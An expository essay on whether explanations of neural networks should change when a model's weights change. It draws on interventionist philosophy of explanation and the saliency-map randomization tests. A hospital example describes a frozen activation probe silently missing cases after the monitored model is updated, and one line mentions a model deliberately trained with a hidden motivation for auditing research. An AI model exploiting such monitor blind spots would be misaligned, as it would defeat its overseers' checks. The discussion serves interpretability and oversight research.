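# Sensitivity to model changes as a criterion for good explanations of AI behavior

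## Explanations of neural networks and the ways a model can change

Sensitivity to model changes is a standard for judging explanations of artificial neural networks. An explanation of what a particular network computes should change if that network is replaced with a very different one. Researchers usually test this by replacing a network's learned parameters with random ones and running the explanation method again, a check that became popular through work on image classifiers in 2018. By contrast, philosophers who hold an interventionist account of explanation value generalizations that still hold when things change. Both sensitivity and stability matter to anyone who uses explanations to oversee AI systems, because developers keep altering those systems.

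### Weights, activations and probes

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple fixed rules. An imaginary network for a bank shows the parts. It takes an applicant's income and debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, and computes two intermediate values and then a score:

- first unit = max(0, 2 × income − debt)
- second unit = max(0, debt − income)
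- score = 3 × first unit − 2 × second unit

The bank lends when the score is above zero. For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, the first unit outputs 6, the second outputs 0 and the score is 18, so the bank lends. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 3 and the score is −6, so the bank refuses.

The six multipliers (2 and −1, −1 and 1, 3 and −2) are the network's weights, and they are the same for every applicant. The two units form a layer, and their values for one applicant, such as 6 and 0, are the activations. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, also have weights and activations, but they have many layers and can have billions of weights or more. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents an explanation tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes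 activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out.

A neural network gets its weights through training, which starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with known answers, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter round of training that starts from the finished weights and uses new examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. This is why even the people who built a network need explanations of it.

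A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects a language model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then fits a score, a weighted sum of the activations, that is high for the harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes how such a probe works as a guardrail by flagging a prompt when its score reaches a threshold.

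A probe's high accuracy is evidence that the activations carry the information, but as Barez and colleagues stress, the rest of the network may never use it. Suppose the bank's network had a third unit that stored the applicant's age, with a weight of 0 between that unit and the score. A probe could read age perfectly, even though age would have no influence on any loan.

### Seven kinds of change

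People change neural networks for many reasons, some scientific and some commercial. Seven kinds of change are relevant to the quality of explanations.

- Randomizing the weights replaces the numbers that training found with random draws, say 0.4 and −1.7 where the bank's network had 2 and −1. The result is an untrained network, with the same units and connections and no knowledge of lending.
- Retraining on shuffled labels keeps the training examples and deals out the answers at random. The bank's records would then show "repaid" or "defaulted" without any relation to the applicant, and the network could at best memorize who got which label.
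- A function-preserving change rewrites the weights and leaves the output the same for every input. Double the 2 and the −1 that feed the first unit, halve the 3 that leads out of it, and every applicant keeps the same score, though the first unit now reads 12 where it used to read 6.
- Retraining from another random start repeats the training on the same data with different initial weights. The bank might get an equally accurate network in which the two units have swapped jobs, or divide the work along other lines.
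- Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, such as 0.74 in place of 0.7431, to save memory. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) lists one small language model at 1,515 megabytes with 16 bits per weight and at 484 megabytes with 4.8.
- Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model to new material. If the bank adds a year of loans from a recession, the first unit's weight on debt might drift from −1 to −1.4.
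- Planting a known defect means training a fault into a model on purpose, so that researchers know beforehand what a good explanation ought to reveal. Anthropic trained a variant of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motivation, and the symptoms included putting chocolate into every recipe.

These changes differ in how much of the original behavior they preserve. Randomizing the weights destroys nearly everything the network could do, while a function-preserving change alters no outputs. Quantization usually alters outputs only slightly, through rounding errors. A network trained from a different random start can match the original's overall accuracy and still give different results for particular applicants. Developers use fine-tuning to change some behaviors, but it may change others unintentionally.

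Researchers can also make smaller changes than randomizing the whole network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the study of networks, lists several altered networks that are easy to build for comparison: a fully randomized copy, a copy with one block of layers reset to random weights, a copy with the activations at some layer rotated, and a copy saved partway through training. If a finding disappears when one block is reset, it depended on something that block had learned, which a comparison with a fully random network can't show.

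### Explanation methods, explanations and two ways to judge them

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually an input, and returns an explanation, which is a specific claim about why that model behaves as it does. One simple method measures how steeply the score rises or falls with each input value. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, it returns +6 for income and −3 for debt. For the applicant the bank refused, it returns +2 and −2. For images, the explanation is often a heatmap, a colored overlay on the parts of the picture that counted most toward the network's answer. Other methods return a simpler model that imitates the original, or sentences in English.

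*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses E(f, x) for the explanation of a model f at an input x. In this notation, a test of sensitivity to model changes holds x fixed, replaces f with an altered model f′, and compares E(f, x) with E(f′, x).

Such a comparison is mainly evidence about the explanation method, and a method that passes a randomization test can still produce a poor explanation in a particular case. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Only six groups involve altering the model, including one that randomizes its weights and one that randomizes its training data. The review argues that such tests help compare methods, but that judging an explanation in actual use requires tests on the unaltered model and explanation.

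*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge will act on it with confidence.

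An explanation can help people without showing how the model reached its answer, so testing whether explanations help is not enough to evaluate them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the hypothetical example of a method that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

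Inspecting heatmaps by eye has a related weakness. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer cannot tell whether the model relies on snow or the explanation method misrepresents a sound model. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a sensible-looking heatmap is no safer, because a flawed method can produce one for a flawed model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgment altogether, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need an explanation.

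They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation only approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A single counterexample therefore proves little about whether a method is good enough for a given task. This seems right, and it makes the criterion of sensitivity harder to apply, since whether an explanation has changed is also a matter of degree.

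The terminology is inconsistent. Subhash and colleagues found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity in different papers. Barez and colleagues use "stability" to mean that a finding survives a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input. Philosophers of explanation use the word differently, for a generalization that still holds when background conditions change.

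### Too little change and too much

Suppose a method prints "income matters most" for every network. For the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, the statement is true of the bank's network. But the method would print it for a network with random weights too, so the output gives the bank no reason to believe it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) calls this trivial invariance, meaning that the output is constant by construction and depends on neither the input nor the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly holds that methods whose output stays the same when the weights are randomized fail to explain anything about the model. Few real methods are this extreme, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that many kinds of methods can return plausible-looking explanations for random networks, and a reader who sees only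 the explanation would not notice.

A method that prints the complete list of weights does take the model into account, but its output changes even when the last digit of a weight is rounded. Someone who had studied the list for one version would have to start again with the next, even if no loan decision had changed. Less extreme explanations share the problem. For example, "The first unit stands at 6" is true of the bank's network but becomes false after the doubling and halving described above, although every applicant's score stays the same.

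An explanation that never changes carries no information about the model, and one that changes with every irrelevant detail is also useless. Barez and colleagues report that some methods for scoring the importance of each part of an input are insensitive to the model's weights, and that some react to changes to the input that have no effect on the model.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that a model's predictions should stay the same under irrelevant changes to the input or its context and respond predictably to relevant ones. The same requirement makes sense for explanations when the model's weights change, but applying it requires knowing which changes are relevant, and researchers disagree about that.

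Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Barez and colleagues argue instead that two models with identical behavior may compute it in radically different ways, for example when one relies on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. If they are right, faithful explanations must sometimes differ between models with identical outputs. Randomizing the weights cannot settle the disagreement, because it also changes the outputs. The two positions differ only on function-preserving changes and on separately trained networks that make the same decisions.

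This has practical consequences outside research. Suppose a hospital runs a chat assistant for patients, and its privacy officer relies on a probe that flags conversations involving personal data. The supplier trained the probe on the model's activations in March. It quantizes the model in June to run it on cheaper machines and fine-tunes it in July on the hospital's own transcripts, but nobody updates the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes it as ordinary for a deployed model to change while its monitor stays frozen.

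In August the weekly number of flags falls from forty to five. Perhaps the probe still works, and patients and the assistant now share less personal data. Or the fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents personal data in its activations, so that the probe scores the wrong combination of numbers and misses most cases. The dashboard looks the same either way and shows no error message. Any test the supplier ran in March covered only the model as it was then. Retesting the probe after every small update would take time and require newly labeled conversations, and if the June quantization barely changed the activations, retesting then would have been of little use. The officer can't learn from the number of flags which updates should leave the probe's readings unchanged and which should not, so she needs another way to find out.

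## What interventionist accounts ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which changes an explanation should survive, mostly with examples from physics and biology. James Woodward set out one of their accounts, interventionism, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Its central idea is that people explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. This account suits neural networks well, since anyone who has a network's weights can change a single number and run the network again.

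### Interventions and what-if questions

On an older theory, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a statement of the circumstances. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, John Jones regularly takes them, and so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain the outcome because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, it would have been the same without them.

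To find out what an outcome depends on, an experimenter has to change one thing without disturbing the others. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a change to X from outside that overrides whatever normally sets X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of watering a plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it. The plant gets more water, but this is not an intervention on the amount of water with respect to the plant's height, because the jet also affects height by damaging the plant.

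Interventions on a network's inputs are easy. For the bank's applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, setting the income to 1 and leaving the debt alone lowers the score from 18 to −6. A real person who loses most of their income may also borrow more, and White and Garcez discuss how such links spoil the advice that lenders' software gives to rejected applicants. These links don't affect the explanation of the network's decision, which concerns only how the network turns the two numbers into a score.

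Hitchcock and Woodward write an explanation as a short argument:

- X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
- Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
- therefore Y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first line gives the actual values of the causes, and the second is a generalization that relates the causes to the outcome. The generalization must give the right outcome for at least one intervention that changes it. It need not be a law of nature, and it can have exceptions. For the bank's applicant, the first line is "income = 5, debt = 4", the second is "score = 6 × income − 3 × debt", and the conclusion is a score of 18. If we set the income to 6, both the formula and the network give 24.

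The second line matters because many tools for explaining AI decisions leave it out. They offer only a counterfactual case, such as "with an income of $35,000 you would have got the loan". White and Garcez imagine a Mr Jones who receives this answer after applying with $32,000. Perhaps the system ignores his income until it reaches exactly $35,000, or perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The single case fits both possibilities, so he still doesn't know how the system treats income.

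*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman 2022) also favors explanations that give generalizations, and cites an experiment that tested them. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that mattered or at predicting the system's decisions. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the decisions. This only partly supports generalizations, though the experimenters suspected that their rules were too narrow because each covered a single decision.

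### Invariance, stability and depth

A generalization is invariant under an intervention on one of its own variables if it still holds afterwards. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, is invariant under moderate stretching but fails when the spring is overextended. The formula for the bank's score also holds only within a range. With the debt at 4, it gives the right score for any income from 4 upwards. At an income of 3 it gives 6, but the network's second unit is on at that income and the true score is 4. On the interventionist account, the formula still explains the applicant's score, because a generalization can be explanatory even if it is invariant only within a limited range.

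Stability concerns whether a generalization still holds under changes in background conditions, which are conditions that do not appear in the generalization. The encyclopedia's example is "smoking causes lung cancer", which holds across background conditions such as different diets and environments.

Hitchcock and Woodward remark that any true generalization will survive a great many changes in background conditions, such as the price of tea in China. They conclude that this stability does not make a generalization explanatory at all. To be explanatory, it must first describe how the outcome would respond to changes in the causes it cites.

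In interventionist accounts, the measure of how good an explanation is, called depth, is the range of changes under which its generalization still holds. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, h = 4.9t² in meters and seconds. It works for different heights near the ground, but not for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius, and not on Mars. A generalization derived from Newton's laws includes the planet's mass and radius as variables and holds in all those cases. It is deeper because it shows more of what the time of fall depends on.

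The move from Galileo to Newton also shows how a background condition can become a variable. Galileo's law treats the earth's mass as part of the background, so the law fails if the mass changes. In Newton's version, the mass is a variable, and the generalization still gives the right answer after an intervention that changes it. Hitchcock and Woodward think that in every interesting case of instability, a generalization is fragile because it leaves out something the outcome depends on. Woodward's later papers treat stability as a virtue in its own right.

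Hitchcock and Woodward judge an explanation's depth by how generally it applies to other states the same system could have been in, not by how many systems it covers. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law about the pressure of gases produces a law that applies to more things than either part, but a chemist learns nothing new from it about what the pressure of a gas depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward also require the range of invariance to include values near the actual ones. They construct a version of Galileo's law that is right only at isolated heights, and compare it to a broken watch that shows the right time twice a day.

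A deeper explanation can be less accurate. A rough formula that a gardener fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height better than a theory of plant physiology, though the theory covers far more circumstances.

A related idea from physics applies more directly to weights. Azhar and Loeb (2020), in *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth*, hold that an explanation is deeper when a wide range of parameter values would have led to the same or a similar observation. A network's weights are such parameters. If the first unit's weight on debt changes from −1 to −1.4, the applicant's score falls from 18 to 13.2 and the bank still lends, so the loan did not depend on the exact weight. Azhar and Loeb say Hitchcock and Woodward's account misses this aspect of depth. They also admit that deciding how wide a range of parameters is reasonable involves some subjectivity. For a network,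 an obvious choice would be the range of changes its developers are likely to make.

### How much detail an explanation should include

Woodward's third virtue, proportionality, comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A proportional explanation cites the detail that makes a difference to the outcome and no more. Yablo illustrated this in 1992 with a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "it pecked because the target was scarlet" seems a worse explanation than "it pecked because the target was red", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one.

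Woodward stated this in 2010 as a two-part condition. An explanation should convey accurate information about when the outcome would and would not have occurred, and it should not distinguish between causes that lead to the same outcome. With a debt of 4, the bank's network lends at every income above 2.5. "The bank lent because the income was exactly 5" therefore resembles the scarlet explanation, and "because the income was above 2.5" resembles the red one.

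The right amount of detail depends on the outcome being explained. Once the income is above 2.5, its exact value doesn't affect whether the applicant gets the loan, but it does affect the score. The first case is an example of what Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls conditional irrelevance, in which finer facts no longer matter to an outcome once the coarser fact is given. Similarly, once a physicist knows the temperature and other large-scale properties of a gas, the position and motion of each molecule add almost nothing to an explanation of the gas's large-scale behavior.

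Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that proportionality gives no reason to prefer red to scarlet when explaining why the pigeon pecks. Interventionists let almost anything with two possible values count as a cause, so she builds a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so an explanation that uses this variable satisfies Woodward's (2010) proportionality condition as written.

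Interventionists could also require an explanation to cover every circumstance that could have led to pecking. This would favor red over scarlet-or-cyan, but the requirement is too strong. If the pigeon would also have pecked after food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to its cerebellum, the best explanation would be "it pecked because it saw red, or got food, or felt a tickle, or received a signal". Hardly anyone would accept this, because it leaves open which of these happened. Similarly, an ecologist who blames a shortage of rabbits on last season's boom in foxes would instead have to blame "foxes, or floods, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake".

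Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability does not solve the problem. The long list of causes does depend on more background conditions than red alone, since red needs light and a working optic nerve, food needs something else, and so on. But one can write all these conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light with a working optic nerve, or food with…". The resulting explanation is perfectly stable and covers everything, but it explains almost nothing.

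Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers by comparing what a person could do with each explanation. Someone who knows that the pigeon pecked because the target was red rather than another color knows that changing the color alone would have prevented the peck. This explanation gives all the information in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. Someone who has only the long list of causes knows that removing them all at once would have prevented the peck, but not that changing the color would have been enough. The long list therefore adds some information but loses some. Blanchard concludes that an explanation should cover alternatives that exclude one another, as colors do, but is no better for adding causes that can occur together.

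That doesn't favor red or the long list over the other, so he adds a principle of specificity. The list suggests that withholding food might have stopped the pecking, but nobody was feeding the pigeon. If explanations are meant to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, it is a flaw for them to suggest ones that would not have.

Woodward concedes that his 2010 condition was inadequate. Besides the scarlet-or-cyan case, he accepts an objection by the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who consider a formula that gives 6 for an input of either 3 or 22. It is fine to say that the 3 caused the 6, but the old condition counted against saying so. Under his new version, people should prefer, other things being equal, the explanation that more fully represents what the outcome depends on. This version disposes of the long list in a different way from Blanchard's.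 An experimenter can blindfold the pigeon, which blocks the effect of color but not the effect of tickling, so color and tickling are separate variables, and merging them hides this.

Together these replies seem to rule out the nearly vacuous explanations, but they do less to rule out excessively detailed ones. A full table of every shade, with "pecks" or "does not peck" beside each, satisfies Woodward's new condition as well as "red" does. He accepts this, and claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one when the finer details are conditionally irrelevant.

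He has another argument against excessive detail, but it applies poorly to AI. He says that only explanations someone can actually produce are candidates, and that nobody can derive the stock market's behavior from fundamental physics. But a neural network's weights are stored on a disk, and a computer can quickly calculate the output for any input. The most detailed account of the network is therefore available, and people can use it to answer every what-if question about inputs. A preference for a shorter explanation has to be justified by the conditional irrelevance of the omitted details and by what people can use.

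AI research has examples of both faults. An image classifier labels a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. Buijsman compares "because these particular pixels are yellow" with "because the picture is mostly yellow", and prefers the second, which probably covers many other pictures that the classifier would get wrong. At the other extreme, he criticizes a definition that would let someone explain a robin classifier by specifying the set of images it labels as robins. A child who asks why a bird is a robin wants to hear about its red breast, and a list of robin sightings would not help.

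### Why a sensitive method can give stable explanations

Interventionists value explanatory generalizations that stay true when background conditions change. This demand is compatible with randomization tests, which count against a method if its output stays the same when the model's weights change. The tests assess the method rather than any single explanation, and a good method should return a different explanation once its old one has become false.

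Two models can give the same output on the same input even though different parts of that input cause it. Suppose a model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ the weights, and both inputs are 1. The output is 3 with weights (3, 0) and also with weights (0, 3), but x₁ produces it only in the first model. Setting x₁ to 0 confirms this, since the first model's output drops to 0 while the second's stays at 3. A method that returns "x₁ produced the output" for both models is therefore wrong about the second.

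Suppose w₁ rises from 3 to 5 while w₂ stays at 0. Raising x₁ by one unit now raises the output by 5, so the claim "Raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 3" becomes false. The weaker claim "Raising x₁ raises the output" remains true.

| Claim about the model at input (1, 1) | Weights (3, 0) | Weights (5, 0) | Weights (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is 3 | true | false | true |
| x₁ produced the output | true | true | false |
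| Raising x₁ raises the output | true | true | false |
| Raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 3 | true | false | false |

A method can be sensitive to model changes and still give stable explanations. For example, a method could use only the sign of w₁ and return "raising x₁ raises the output", "raising x₁ lowers the output" or "x₁ has no effect". It would give the same answer for weights of 3 and 5, a different answer for 0, and another for −2. Its explanations are stable because each is true of a wide range of models, and the method is sensitive because it changes its answer whenever the old one would be false.

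Let E(f, x) again be a method's explanation of model f at input x, and let T(C) be the set of models of which a claim C is true. If the method gives only true explanations, f always belongs to T(E(f, x)). If another model f′ lies outside this set, the explanation is false of f′, so the method must return a different one for f′. If f′ lies inside the set, the explanation is also true of f′, and the method may return it again. An explanation C of f is stable if T(C) includes many models near f. The method can still change its answer for models outside that set.

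The argument depends on distinguishing an explanation that stays true from a method that keeps printing the same words. If a program prints "income matters most" for every network, the sentence becomes false when someone swaps in a network that relies on debt. Printing it every time therefore does not make it stable in Woodward's sense.

Stability and informativeness are still in tension. "At least one input affects the output" is true of every version of the small model except the one with both weights at 0. A method that returned this sentence would be truthful and would almost never need to change its explanation, but people would learn very little from it about the particular model. Making a claim vaguer so that it lasts longer usually makes it less informative in this way. Hitchcock and Woodward instead widen a generalization's range by adding the missing variables, as with Newton and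 Galileo, so that it holds in more circumstances and can also be used to answer more questions.

The argument also limits what a sensitivity test can show. A method may change its explanation when the old one is still true. For example, it might return "x₁ produced the output" at weights (3, 0) and "raising x₁ raises the output" at weights (5, 0), though both claims are true of both models. A method that selected explanations at random would also change them often. So a changed explanation does not show that a method is faithful, and an unchanged explanation is evidence against the method only if that explanation is false of the new model. To apply the criterion, a researcher needs independent grounds for thinking that the explanation should have changed.

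### When weights are background and when they are variables

Whether an explanation should mention the weights depends on the question. Suppose a user asks why the model with weights (3, 0) output 3 rather than 0. The answer is "output = 3 × x₁, and x₁ was 1". The weights are background conditions here, as the earth's mass is for Galileo's law. The generalization holds for all inputs but fails if w₁ changes, which is not a flaw in an answer to this question.

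Suppose a developer has updated the model and the user asks why the same input gives 5 when it used to give 3. The input can't explain the difference because it hasn't changed. The answer has to be "output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₁ went from 3 to 5". The weights are now explanatory variables, so the update that made the first generalization false is an intervention that the second one covers.

Causal abstraction matches the steps of an algorithm to parts of a network. Researchers who use it change activations and keep the weights fixed, so they normally treat the weights as background. The hospital's privacy officer can't do that when she asks why the number of flags fell, because the supplier's two updates are among the possible causes. She can't learn whether the updates were responsible from an explanation that takes the weights for granted.

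If weights are treated as variables, a strict intervention on one weight must not affect the output through changes to other weights. Fine-tuning rarely meets this condition because it usually changes several weights at once. If an update moves w₁ from 3 to 5 and w₂ from 0 to 1, the output at (1, 1) rises from 3 to 6, but the change in w₁ accounts for only 2 of the 3 points. Randomizing all the weights at once has the same problem, and resetting one block of layers at a time partly avoids it.

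Buijsman goes furthest in treating the model as a variable. He first defines explanation for a single algorithm b. An explanation of b's output for an input X₁ is a rule G that matches b, within a chosen margin of error, both at X₁ and at some other input where b gives a different output. Small decision trees that imitate a model can meet this standard, but heatmaps do not, because they show which parts of an image matter without showing how the output depends on them. He still considers heatmaps useful for spotting problems, such as a tank detection program that relies on the sky.

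One thing that would make such a rule deeper, he says, is applying to more than one model. A classifier recognized a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because nearly all the training photographs of tench showed people holding their catch. The same rule explains both this classifier and a hiring program that rejects women for engineering jobs: "An irrelevant feature went along with the right answer in the training data, so using it was the easiest way to become accurate."

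Buijsman distinguishes this kind of generality from that of explanation methods. A method can be completely general even if each of its explanations fits only one network. For example, a tool that builds decision trees may work on any model, but the tree it builds for one model usually gives no information about the next. He makes the same distinction between methods and explanations here, though for a different purpose.

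Buijsman's proposal is hard to reconcile with Hitchcock and Woodward, who deny that an explanation improves merely because it applies to more systems. By their standard, learning that the hiring program has the same flaw does not deepen anyone's understanding of the fish classifier. Buijsman's better argument is that the explanation also shows how the classifier itself would have behaved if trained on other photographs. Adding pictures of tench without fingers should make it more reliable, which an explanation that mentions only the finished weights does not show. On this reading, the other models are relevant because they are versions of this classifier that different training could have produced, and the training data is another variable on which its output depends.

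He doesn't say how to decide which other models are relevant, beyond suggesting variations of the same algorithm with different training data, or algorithms of the same type. For someone who oversees a deployed system, the obvious choices are its earlier and later versions. The hospital's assistant had three versions between March and July, and an explanation of the fall in flags has to hold for at least two of them.

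## Saliency maps for networks with randomized weights

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows how much each pixel of an image counted toward a network's answer. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways to compute one but had few principled ways to choose among them, and they often judged them by how good the results looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that anyone with access to the network can run.

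One example is a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produces virtually indistinguishable maps for this network and for one of the same design with completely random weights. A doctor looking at one of the maps couldn't tell which network it came from.

### How the methods compute a map

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "tabby cat". Let S(x) be the score for one class when the image is x, a list of pixel values. Three of the methods have short formulas, in which ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry:

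- gradient: E(x) = ∂S/∂x
- gradient times input: E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x
- integrated gradients: E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The gradient is how steeply the score changes with each input. For the bank's successful applicant, it was +6 for income and −3 for debt. Gradient times input multiplies these by the applicant's income of 5 and debt of 4, which gives 30 and −12. These add up to the score of 18.

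Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, usually a black image, to the actual input. For this applicant and a baseline of zero, it also gives 30 and −12, because the gradient is the same all along the path. The methods give different results when the gradient changes along the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Increasing x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated gradients returns 0.993, the whole difference in output.

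Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient. A computer finds the ordinary gradient by working backward from the score through the layers, and a unit that output zero passes nothing back. Guided backpropagation also sets negative values to zero as they pass back through a unit. In the bank's network, the refused applicant, with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, turned on only the second unit, whose weight on the score is −2. Guided backpropagation sets that −2 to zero, so the applicant's map is blank.

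GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid showing where its pattern occurs. GradCAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds the grids together weighted by these averages, and sets negative results to zero. The map is coarse because the grids are much smaller than the image. Guided GradCAM gets finer detail by multiplying the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

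### Randomizing weights and shuffling labels

To test whether a method depends on the weights, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, computed maps for the same images again and measured how similar the two sets were. In one version they randomized the layers in a cascade, starting at the top, where the network produces its class scores, and working down until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In another version they randomized a single layer and left the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

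The label test compares the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Suppose the images are CT scans and the labels are diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same when a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they can't have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

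Besides Inception v3, they tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, in which every unit has a connection to every unit of the next layer. They trained both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pixel values, with the signs kept
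- the same correlation with the signs dropped
- the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges in each part of an image

To calibrate these four measures, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on each measure.

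### What changed and what stayed

Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and GradCAM maps. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. Since GradCAM maps did change, guided GradCAM presumably gets its stability from the guided backpropagation map it includes.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to interpret. The shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the maps for its photograph after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps also clearly resembled the originals as measured by rank correlation without signs, SSIM and the histogram measure. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

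A five-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixel values are (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0), with two bright pixels and three black ones. If the trained network's gradient is (0.5, −2, 1, 3, −1), gradient times input is (0, 0, 0.9, 2.4, 0). If the random network's gradient is (−1, 1, −2, 1.5, 2), it is (0, 0, −1.8, 1.2, 0). The black pixels get zero in both maps, whatever their gradients. The rank correlation between the maps is 0.88 for absolute values and 0.25 for signed values. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random numbers and also found that the image dominates the result, especially when most of the image is black, as with handwritten digits.

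The sign of a pixel's value shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the score, so scrambling the signs changes the explanation. But many displays show only absolute values, and in those the maps for the two networks would look nearly the same. The 2018 paper therefore gives no simple verdict on integrated gradients, though it lists gradients and GradCAM as passing and the two guided methods as failing.

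The label test had similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still marked most of each digit as evidence for the answer, which looks plausible. Integrated gradients again kept the outline of the digit, though many attributions changed sign. An analyst could easily have mistaken the maps from the network that had memorized random labels for legitimate ones.

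### Edge detectors and recovered images

An edge detector highlights places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain what a network does. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found that it looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. Because objects have edges, an edge detector often highlights exactly what a viewer expects the network to have used, and the viewer may mistake this match for confirmation that the highlighted areas explain the network's behavior.

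They also explained why edges appear in the maps, using a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the results into a score. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it have positive outputs. In an even region, the same units are positive around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, a different set of units is positive, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This explanation also applies to an untrained filter.

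A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had proved a more specific result about guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the method produces a map that is approximately the input image. The plain gradient in the same network is approximately random noise.

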